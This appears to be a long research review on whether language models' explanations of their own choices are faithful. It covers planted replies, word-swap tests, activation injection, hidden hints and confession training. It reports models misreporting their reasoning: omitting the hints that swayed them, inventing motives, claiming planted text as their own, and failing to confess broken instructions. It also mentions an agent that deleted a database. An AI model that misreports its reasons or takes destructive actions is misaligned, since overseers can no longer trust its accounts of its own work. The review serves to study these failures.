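Wu repeated the calm misstatement test after asking the models to answer with only a label. Acceptance of the misstatement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. The surge "from near-zero to over 50%" in the paper's abstract is the result for DeepSeek-R1, not for the whole group. Six models still caught nearly every misstatement, and one caught more when it had given no reasons.

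DeepSeek-R1 still had the information it needed, because the letter in the context contradicted the user as plainly as before. Wu suggests that some models compare the user's claim with the wording of their own earlier argument, while others go back to the two replies. Another possibility is that a written argument for B makes it awkward to continue with an argument for A, while a single letter is easy to ignore. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and the experiment removed its reasoning from the transcript, leaving only the letter. This put it in much the same position as an agent that finds a deletion in its log without the thinking that preceded it.

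A model that corrects the user in this test has read its transcript accurately, but an outsider with the same transcript could make the same correction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if nobody could have inferred it from the model's earlier outputs. Correcting the letter doesn't meet that requirement. A model could also correctly report which reply it chose and still give a false reason for choosing it.

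### An answer labeled as the model's own

A label that credits a model with an answer can change what the model does next, even if the answer stays the same. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models questions with two possible answers, mostly about the latitude of cities. They then let each model answer again after giving it advice from an invented adviser model, whose accuracy they stated. In some trials the model's first answer stayed visible, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

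Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. When it could see the answer and received no advice, it never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that option by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information. When the researchers told it that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared. It then changed the answer in 33.2 percent of trials with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden.

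Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was merely copying the visible answer. They used a task it always got right, picking the even one of two numbers, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer in 74.5 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers, so it was rereading the question. But in about a quarter of trials, it kept a wrong answer it had never given. That figure averages over different kinds of advice, so the label may not be the only reason the model kept the answer.

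The researchers attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency like the one psychologists have found in people. Relying on an earlier answer can also be reasonable, as when someone trusts a solution they worked out yesterday, but that would not explain why an answer from a similar model made no difference.

Nobody asked these models for reasons, so the study bears on explanations only indirectly. It suggests that a model tends to defend an act its transcript presents as its own, whether or not it performed the act. The PocketOS agent did the opposite and condemned the deletion, perhaps partly because a question from an owner who has just lost a database is strong opposing advice. In the study, Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight. Even with its own answer in view, it revised its confidence about twice as much as the rules of probability justified.

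### Swapping words while the model writes

Only the user's statement was false in Wu's test, but *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) altered the model's own text. As a model answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" in the model's answers with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before the model computed the next token. The model therefore continued from a text in which it appeared to have written "scarf" itself. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models, each with 100 questions and 101 substitute words, and a jury of three other models classified the replies.

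Depending on the model, between 62 and 97 percent of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Between 1 and 46 percent remarked that the word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1 percent of all replies stated that a word had been switched, and no model exceeded 1.3 percent. One substitute was a hint, the phrase "Mandela effect", which names a false memory that many people share. It raised the rate of remarks from 16 to 22 percent, but it raised the rate of incoherent or fixated replies more, from 78 to 89 percent.

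Models that remarked on the word usually gave a false cause for it. When asked how many letters the English alphabet has, Qwen2.5-14B attributed the "doormat" in its answer to a typo in the user's question. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered how many days there are in a week, then wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" by writing that it had been trying to be playful.

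Guessing at a typo is reasonable because typos are common and nobody had told the models that a program might edit their words. A person reading the same text would probably guess the same. Saying "I was trying to be playful" goes further by giving a motive for a word the model did not choose. Cetoli calls this confabulated agency. It resembles the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel. In both cases, the speaker saw an act that seemed to be its own but had no access to what had produced it.

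During the test, the program kept replacing "the" while the model commented on the problem, so a model that tried to name the missing word could not write it. One of the few replies that mentioned a substitution came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The strictest label may therefore understate what some models could have reported, though they could still have written that something was changing their words.

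Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher for tokens the model considered less likely. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in an undisturbed answer. He concludes that every model registers the tampering internally but almost none can describe what happened. The rise shows that the substituted word made the text harder to predict, as a typo would, but not that any model represented the word as someone else's. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the standard template may have turned off reasoning in some of them.

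### Planting an earlier reply

A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn, so that the transcript shows it as the model's own. Safety researchers use prefills to see how a model continues from a bad start. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognize prefills. They wrote 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then prefilled text that took the side opposite to the model's answer.

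When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its earlier text was a prefill, it identified 9 to 35 percent of the planted texts, depending on the planting method. It never disowned text it had written. More persistent prompting raised the identification rate for planted reasoning to 95 percent, so the lower figures are not the maximum.

When the planted text was a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28 percent of trials but still claimed the planted reply as its own. In one example, the planted reply expressed a preference for blockbusters because they push technical boundaries. Asked for a final answer, the model wrote, "Honestly? Indie games", and praised their creative risks without mentioning that it had apparently changed its mind. The model may have remembered its real opinion, but it could also have formed the same preference again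 from the same weights.

Models were no more reliable when the transcript showed work on software repairs, and their claims of authorship often depended on cues that had little to do with who wrote the text. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones, so Wang and colleagues suggest that these models' answers mix authorship with credit. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent, answered "not me" almost every time, including for most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes judged authorship by formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages.

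### Changing what the model had in mind

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model uses anything besides the text when it says if it meant a word. He gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind as they read it. He filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically replied that it was an accident.

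A model could reach that verdict in two ways. It could reread the sentence and infer that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or it could consult what it had been about to say, which its activations from before the reply might still contain. Lindsey tried to tell these apart by changing the activations but not the text.

To get a pattern that stood for bread, he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Then he ran the conversation again and added this pattern to the activations for the sentence, before the planted reply. This made the model more likely to say that it had meant the word and to explain why the word had come to mind. In one printed example it explained this confidently. In the "bread" example it offered a reason, recognized that the reason was bizarre, and backed away from it.

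Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and several controls:

- He added the pattern for a different, random word, to check that the effect depended on the matching concept and not on any disturbance.
- He added the right pattern later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word. This did not have a similar effect, so the pattern had to be there before the planted reply.
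- He asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the added pattern had not simply overwritten it.

The timing control is the strongest evidence that the model uses its earlier states. If the pattern only made the model more likely to agree that it had meant "bread", adding it during the question should have had the same effect. Lindsey concludes that some models, most clearly Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, compare a reply with what they were earlier disposed to say.

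*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat training leads open-weight models to nearly settle the topic of their reply to an open-ended request before they write the first word. By then, there is often something like an intention for them to consult. The models can also report prefills when asked, using a mechanism that operates only immediately before they give their verdict. They therefore seem to work out the verdict when asked, rather than read it from a label stored with the reply.

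The other reading is that the experiment led the model to give a false reason. The model did not write "bread", and an experimenter added the pattern, so any reason the model gave for the word coming to mind was wrong. Lindsey himself calls these explanations confabulated.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different parts of the answer. The yes-or-no verdict depended on activations from before the reply, which someone reading the transcript doesn't have. The reason that followed could have come from anyone trying to connect the sentence with bread. An answer can begin with a claim that has some basis in the model's earlier state and continue, in the same confident tone, with an invented explanation.

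Even the model's judgment about whether it meant to say the word may rest on something simpler than a remembered intention. The added pattern might have made the sentence seem related to bread, so the word looked like a natural response. The copying test shows that the model could still read the sentence, but not what the model associated with it. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind, a circuit that measures how likely the reply was given the earlier activations. This would let a model judge whether a word fits without recalling a decision to say it.

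Lindsey lists further limits. He used only one or a few wordings of each test, models never encounter added patterns in training, and the pattern for "bread" may carry other meanings. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 detected an added concept only about 20 percent of the time, even under the best conditions. The prefill test also worked best at a different depth of the network than his other tests, which suggests several narrow abilities rather than one general ability to inspect past states. And the prefill test asked about one word in the previous turn, which is a very different task from explaining why an agent ran a command twenty steps earlier.

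### How these tests compare with choice blindness

| Experiment | What was false | Where the truth remained |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped faces | The photograph | The participant's memory |
| Wu's models | The user's statement | The model's earlier turn |
| Kumaran and colleagues, wrong answers | The answer shown as the model's | The question, which the model could answer again |
| Cetoli | Words in the model's answer | Activations from before each swap |
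| Wang and colleagues | Part or all of a reply | The model's stable preference |
| Lindsey | A one-word reply, and in some trials earlier activations | Unaltered activations, in trials without an added pattern |

The most important difference is that participants in the face experiments could check the photograph only against their memory, while Wu's models could check the user's claim against a written statement of their choice. So although most people missed the swap and most of the models caught the misstatement, these results don't show that models know their own choices better. Planting a false reply is closer to swapping the photographs, because it makes the record itself wrong.

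The falsehood also came from a user rather than a photograph. A photograph involves no social pressure, but a user who says "you preferred Response A" gives a model trained to be agreeable a reason to go along. Grassi and colleagues argue that people may also have stayed quiet out of politeness. Cetoli's word swaps avoid this problem because no one asserts anything, but the model also isn't asked about its choice.

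Swapping a person's choice for an option they rejected can also shift their preference. A model can likewise argue for a reply it rejected, but any change in its preference will not carry into a new session unless the new context includes a record of it. Within a session, the transcript can shift a model's preference in a similar way, as when Shkolnikov's models kept preferring a randomly sampled option.

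Johansson and colleagues compared people's explanations of real and false choices, but none of the model experiments makes this comparison. Wu scored whether models accepted the false statement, Cetoli's jury labeled reactions, and Lindsey's judge recorded only whether the model claimed the word. Wu's data would allow the comparison, because the control trials asked models for the same kind of explanation of a real choice. For now, only individual examples support the claim that models explain false choices as convincingly as real ones.

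The studies also tested older models than those now in use. Wu's newest Claude model was Haiku 4.5, and the OpenAI model was GPT-4o-mini. The newest model Kumaran and colleagues tested was o1-preview, and Lindsey's was Claude Opus 4.1. Wang and colleagues tested the most recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. Results from older models are a poor guide to these, since even Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved very differently when asked which software repairs were their own. If Wu's bare-label test were repeated, recent Claude models might also have the full argument for their choice in their retained reasoning, which the user who misstates that choice can't see.

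## Whether a model's stated reasons match what caused its answer

Researchers falsified the record in the experiments with planted replies and swapped words. Most users who question an agent have a true record but doubt the reasons the agent adds to it. To check those reasons, a researcher has to know what caused the answer, usually by controlling the cause.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match the factors that produced its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds, which doesn't indicate how faithful it is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

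### Changing one factor

The standard test changes one thing in the question, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan wanted (A) to be helpful or (B) to take credit, a model picks A. The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model picks B. Only that word differs, so they attribute the switch to it. A faithful explanation of B mentions the secrecy. If the model repeats that Jordan was being generous, or gives some other argument for B, its explanation omits what changed the answer.

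It isn't enough to count mentions in the cases where the answer switched, because a model that mentions everything would score perfectly. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a correlation. Each test question falls into one of four groups:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | *a* | *b* |
| Word didn't change the answer | *c* | *d* |

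The correlation is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Suppose the inserted word changes 40 answers out of 100, and the model mentions it in 30 of those 40 cases. If the model also mentions the word in 45 of the other 60 cases, it does so 75 percent of the time whether or not the word changed the answer, so the correlation between mentioning the word and changing the answer is zero. If it mentions the word in only 12 of the other 60, the correlation is about 0.55. A score based only on the 40 changed answers would be 75 percent either way.

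Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Removing a comma can also change an answer, although nobody would expect an explanation to mention the comma. A model may ignore the text and answer from general knowledge, and asking for an explanation may itself alter the answer. Cheah and colleagues address the role of chance by having the software always choose the most likely token. The other objections are harder to meet. A tiny change in wording can cause an answer even if no reader would accept it as a reason. In that case, the most faithful explanation may be "my answer to this question isn't stable", which models seldom give.

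Which answer the model is asked to explain also matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a cue that favors one option, then asks the model to explain that option whether or not the model chose it. A model that resisted the cue is therefore justifying an answer it did not choose, as Wu's models did when a user credited them with the rejected reply. The explanation can be unfaithful to the model's choice only when the model followed the cue, because otherwise it never chose that option.

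### Undisclosed hints and schoolbook addition

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made the test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A, followed by a new question. In another version, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the cues and instead supported the cued option with arguments about the question.

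In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. An agent could therefore read back its saved reasoning accurately and still leave out the consideration that changed its decision, because the reasoning never contained it.

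Tests that check whether a model discloses its use of a hint have become less useful as models have improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests depend on models falling for the hints, which newer models do less often. A model that ignores every hint has nothing to disclose, so its explanations go untested. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote that it had no workable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning was faithful.

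In a second Anthropic project in 2025, researchers examined a model's computation directly, without using hints. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features represented the approximate size of the sum, and another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

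The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is false, with the small reservation that the researchers traced an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. Anyone who saw "36 + 59 = 95" would have guessed the same explanation. But the example is weaker evidence about reasons than it first appears, because the parallel paths in the addition are operations inside a single step, below the level at which a model could weigh one consideration against another. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintance couldn't say how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name, but nobody concludes from this that he doesn't know why he moved house. The fair complaint is that the model claimed to know its method when it could have written that it didn't.

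### Answers settled before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning can't be what led to it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to reason step by step about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They then took the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and for those it went on to answer "no". This difference served as a probe, a pattern they could compare with the activations for new questions.

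The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behavior, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. On sports it ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, and on logical deduction from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, so there the models seem to have worked out at least part of the answer as they wrote.

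When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, they confirmed that the reasoning often made little difference. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than a fifth of the answers changed. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. An answer can therefore still change even when a probe can read it in advance.

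Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activations toward the opposite answer while it was writing. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions, and the reasoning changed to fit the new answers. When asked about a sentence involving Lionel Messi, one model started from a true premise without the push, but with it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and reached the wrong answer. In other cases the model's premises were all true but its conclusion didn't follow from them.

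The researchers know why the answer changed, because they caused it. The invented premise resembles the chicken-shed explanation, but the push acted on every token of the reasoning, so the false belief about Messi may have helped produce the wrong answer as well as justify it. These are also small models from 2024, and when the researchers checked a model trained to reason, neither kind of push changed many answers.

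Committing to an answer early doesn't by itself make the explanation unfaithful. Someone can immediately decide to decline an invitation because the host was rude to her, then take a minute to put that reason into words. Her explanation comes after the decision but still gives its real cause. The probe shows that the answer came early but not what caused it, so it can't distinguish her case from that of someone who looks for a respectable excuse.

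*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its errors doesn't indicate how good its judgments are. In explanations given after learning it was wrong, DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a related word 68 times out of 114, far more often than any other model. Claude Fable 5 did so in 18 of 96. But when the models had only the texts to go on, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy (23 percent, compared with 33 for random guessing) and the highest average confidence (88 percent).

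That conclusion holds for these data, but it leaves open whether the diagnosis was true. DeepSeek V4 made the most errors, and they matched a stereotype, with formal writing assigned to an older author. If the model often stereotypes and often says so, it may be describing itself correctly. Claude Fable 5 matched all three texts correctly in 33 of its 36 sessions without extra context, so it had fewer errors to explain. DeepSeek's explanations are weaker as testimony because the user had just revealed the right ages, and anyone who saw the texts, the wrong guesses and the right answers could have given the same diagnosis. The study used only three short texts, and its word count doesn't separate self-criticism from other uses of the word.

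The models also had to state a brief cue for each guess when they made it. Those cues went into the transcript before the answers were known, so comparing them with the later explanations would show how much of each diagnosis was new.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne and colleagues instead hold that a model's explanation of the rule behind its answer should let a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. This can be tested without tricking the model.

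They used seven public datasets. Six describe people, such as patients or employees, by a list of features, and the seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a car should hit. A model might read that a male patient in his forties has chest pain, normal blood pressure and no angina during exercise, then say whether he has heart disease and explain its answer. The researchers then chose a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other models, the predictors, each guessed the first model's answer to this second case, once knowing only its first answer and once with its explanation as well.

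The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two guesses. Because a predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also divide the gain by the share of cases it was getting wrong:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 10 points and the normalized gain is 10/30, or 33 percent.

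Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from all 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped the predictors. The raw gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain, which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family explained themselves better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

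Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly, however honest its explanations are. For two of the models, the researchers calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. It scored 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6, and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations scored 34.9. Most of the shortfall therefore wasn't due to randomness.

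Some explanations were misleading, which the averages don't show. In 5.8 to 15.1 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. The principle applied equally to both cases, so it can't fully explain the choices. Normalized gain was lowest on these dilemmas, at 6 percent, and highest on a diabetes dataset, at 43 percent. Outside the dilemmas, misleading explanations were mostly associated with features such as education and occupation, not race or sex, which suggests that the models had trouble putting their criteria into words more than that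 they hid them.

This is good evidence that explanations carry information about how a model decides, but weaker evidence that they report how it made the particular decision being explained. Suppose a woman turns down a flat and thinks of the traffic outside only when asked why. If she really does dislike traffic, her answer will help a friend predict which flats she will refuse next, although traffic played no part in her refusal of this one. A model has the same weights when it explains as when it answered, so it too can construct a new reason that fits its general tendencies. That reason would score as well as a remembered one on the test used by Mayne and colleagues. The researchers also tested models that had no obvious motive to mislead, and they say that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

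### Training models to disclose more

Models explain themselves better after training, but Cheah and colleagues found that identifying what influences an answer and mentioning it in an explanation are separate skills. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to predict whether an inserted phrase would change their answer. The correlation between these predictions and the actual effects rose from near zero to more than 0.66. Yet when the same models explained their answers normally, they still had trouble mentioning the phrases they could now identify.

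The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its explanation mentioned an influential phrase or left out one that had made no difference. The correlation between a phrase's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions not used in training. The researchers also checked whether the model was cheating, for example by copying large parts of the question into its explanation to guarantee a match, and ruled this out.

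The skill carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on randomly inserted words, Llama became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training on user opinions didn't make it better at disclosing inserted words. Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. It is therefore uncertain how much such training would help an agent explain a credential error, which is very different from an inserted word. The reward also doesn't detect when an explanation mentions the right factor but misdescribes its role.

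OpenAI's confession training has the narrower aim of getting a model to report honestly on whether it followed instructions. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen et al., 2025), a model first answers a request, then writes a separate report that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed them and notes any doubts. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower the model's reward. In tests meant to provoke bad behavior from a version of GPT-5, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

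Such a report is mainly about *what* the model did. Another model with the same transcript could check a claim like "I didn't run the tests," and much of the PocketOS agent's reply consisted of such claims. A confession may also include a motive, such as wanting to finish quickly, but the low rate of missed confessions is no evidence that the motive is right. For someone investigating an accident, this kind of training makes the agent better at pointing to what is in its log, but it doesn't settle whether the agent can provide any information beyond the log.

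### What a model knows that an outsider doesn't

Binder, Chua and colleagues gave models a version of the observer test in *Looking Inward* (published in 2025). They trained one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the reply or whether it would favor the short-term option. They trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's replies. The first model predicted its own replies better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. When the researchers changed the first model's behavior through further training, its predictions changed accordingly. The method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of longer replies.

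*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no evidence that models have special access to their own knowledge of grammar. The study asked 21 open-weight models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. If a model could consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a closely similar model, but they didn't. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Models estimating their own sampling temperature did not meet this requirement.

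The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles do. Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, and Song and colleagues did not. The comparison models also differed, and a near-twin is much harder to beat than a model from another company.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted a kind of task used with people choosing homes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as between apartments, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, although the training had shown them only choices. Further training in reporting made them more accurate, including about choices outside that training. Because the researchers had set the weights, they could measure exactly how wrong each report was. Accurate reports aren't enough to pass an observer test, though,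 because an outsider who studied the same choices could also estimate the weights.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending with a line such as "Hint: A", arranged so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. As an outside comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. Without training, Qwen reported that the hint mattered in only 8.6 percent of cases.

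| Who explained Qwen's answers | Entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% |

The 25-point gap between the trained models is large, but its source is unclear. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out the question as it normally would, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The copy's advantage comes from sharing Qwen's knowledge and habits, and it needn't involve inspecting how Qwen reached the original answer.

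Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this reading. They trained several models to describe what particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. On a 100-point scale, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, which was not a statistically significant difference. Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger but less similar internally, scored at most 74.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The researchers suggest that a model explains a target better when their activations are more similar, which would mean that similarity to the target matters more than being the same model.

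Mayne and colleagues ran an observer test without any special training. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and checked which explanation helped the predictors more. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, even when the outside model was stronger. For most families, part of this advantage could come from hidden reasoning that the outside model hadn't read. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest, though still reliable. The outside models worked from a single answer, whereas Morris's observers saw a hundred choices, so an outside model with more of a model's history might close a gap of two points.

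In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined what kind of introspective access a model might have. They repeated Lindsey's test on two large open-weight models, adding the activation pattern for a concept and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. At the most favorable setting, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies, and it never reported one in 30 trials without an injection. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of coherent replies at any setting, and 74.8 percent of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

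The researchers compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model seems to register that something is unusual and then fills in the content from whatever comes easily. The evidence that it registers anything needs some care, because the injections also led it to agree with absurd claims. At one setting, it reported 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often.

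Models do even worse on questions about an earlier state. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply, the model named the right concept far less often. Many of its correct answers had therefore come from the injected pattern pushing the concept into its words as it wrote, so they are poor evidence that the model could look back at its earlier activations.

### One log, two readers

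Suppose an investigator has the log of a deletion, with the agent's reasoning removed, and can show it either to the model that ran the command or to another model. None of these experiments tested exactly this, but they suggest what would happen. Without special training, the original model will probably be slightly better than the other at describing what the original tends to treat as a reason, as in Mayne and colleagues' comparison. If the other model is a near relative, Song and colleagues' results and the Llama comparison suggest that there may be no difference. After training like Li and colleagues', the original model might do much better than an unrelated model.

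Even a large advantage wouldn't show that the model was reporting the reason it had acted on. The same weights may reach the same conclusion again from the log more often than a stranger would. That makes the conclusion a good prediction of the agent's reason, but treating it as a reason the agent already had before the command would be deferred commitment. The prediction is also likely to fail in the cases that most need explaining, such as when the software sampled an unlikely command or when a file that influenced the agent is missing from the log.

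If a model is asked to explain its answer in the same session, it has more information than an outsider who sees only the log. Its reasoning may still omit what influenced the answer, as when models used hints without disclosing them, and it seems to have poor access to the content of its earlier activations.

The wording of a log can also mislead its reader. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible data-submission task. With every command, the models had to rate how unpleasant their state was from 1 to 7. One tool did nothing but was described as clearing internal buffers and returning the system to a neutral state. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. The description alone was enough to produce the whole effect.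 The models were rating a current state, not explaining a past act, and Szeider allows that the description may have changed some real internal state, which the models then reported correctly. If explanations respond to labels in the same way, an agent may explain that it was being careful because a command is labeled "safe cleanup" in its log. A second model reading the same label could well agree, but their agreement would not be evidence that either was right.

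## When an answer drawn from a record counts as testimony

A model might not be giving testimony even if it explained its own log better than a stranger could. Philosophers disagree about what testimony requires, but they use the word broadly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, in a courtroom or anywhere else.

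### Knowledge, reliability and assurance

On one account, a speaker who gives testimony passes on knowledge. Michael Dummett defended this account in "Testimony and Memory". In his view, memory keeps what a person has learned and testimony passes it to someone else, so a chain of speakers can supply knowledge only if the first speaker had it. Tyler Burge developed a related view in "Content Preservation" (1993), that people may accept what others present to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it.

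On this account, no memory or diary can supply the reason for a past act if nobody knew it at the time. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about the shopper who took the rightmost pair of stockings, she never knew that its position had influenced her choice. Even if she remembered the whole afternoon perfectly, she could not report that cause from memory.

Jennifer Lackey argues that the speaker's words matter, not what is in her mind. In a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) agrees that people can learn facts from a speaker who doesn't believe what she is saying, as long as her testimony is reliable. In Lackey's best-known example, a creationist teacher does her job and tells her class that humans descended from other hominids. Her pupils come to know this although she doesn't believe it.

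If we apply Lackey's account to reasons for acting, it does not matter whether a speaker remembers or infers her reasons, so long as her statements about them are reliable. But a friend who had watched her for years might be equally reliable. A listener can use the account to decide whether to believe an explanation, but it gives him no particular reason to ask the person who acted.

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. It develops Angus Ross's idea that telling gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, because the speaker explicitly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) contrasts this with a picture he finds in Plotinus, who imagined souls that have left their bodies and know each other's thoughts without speaking. If speech were useful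 only as a sign of what people believe, silent access to their beliefs would be an improvement. Moran denies that it would be, because someone who merely detects a belief has no one vouching for its truth.

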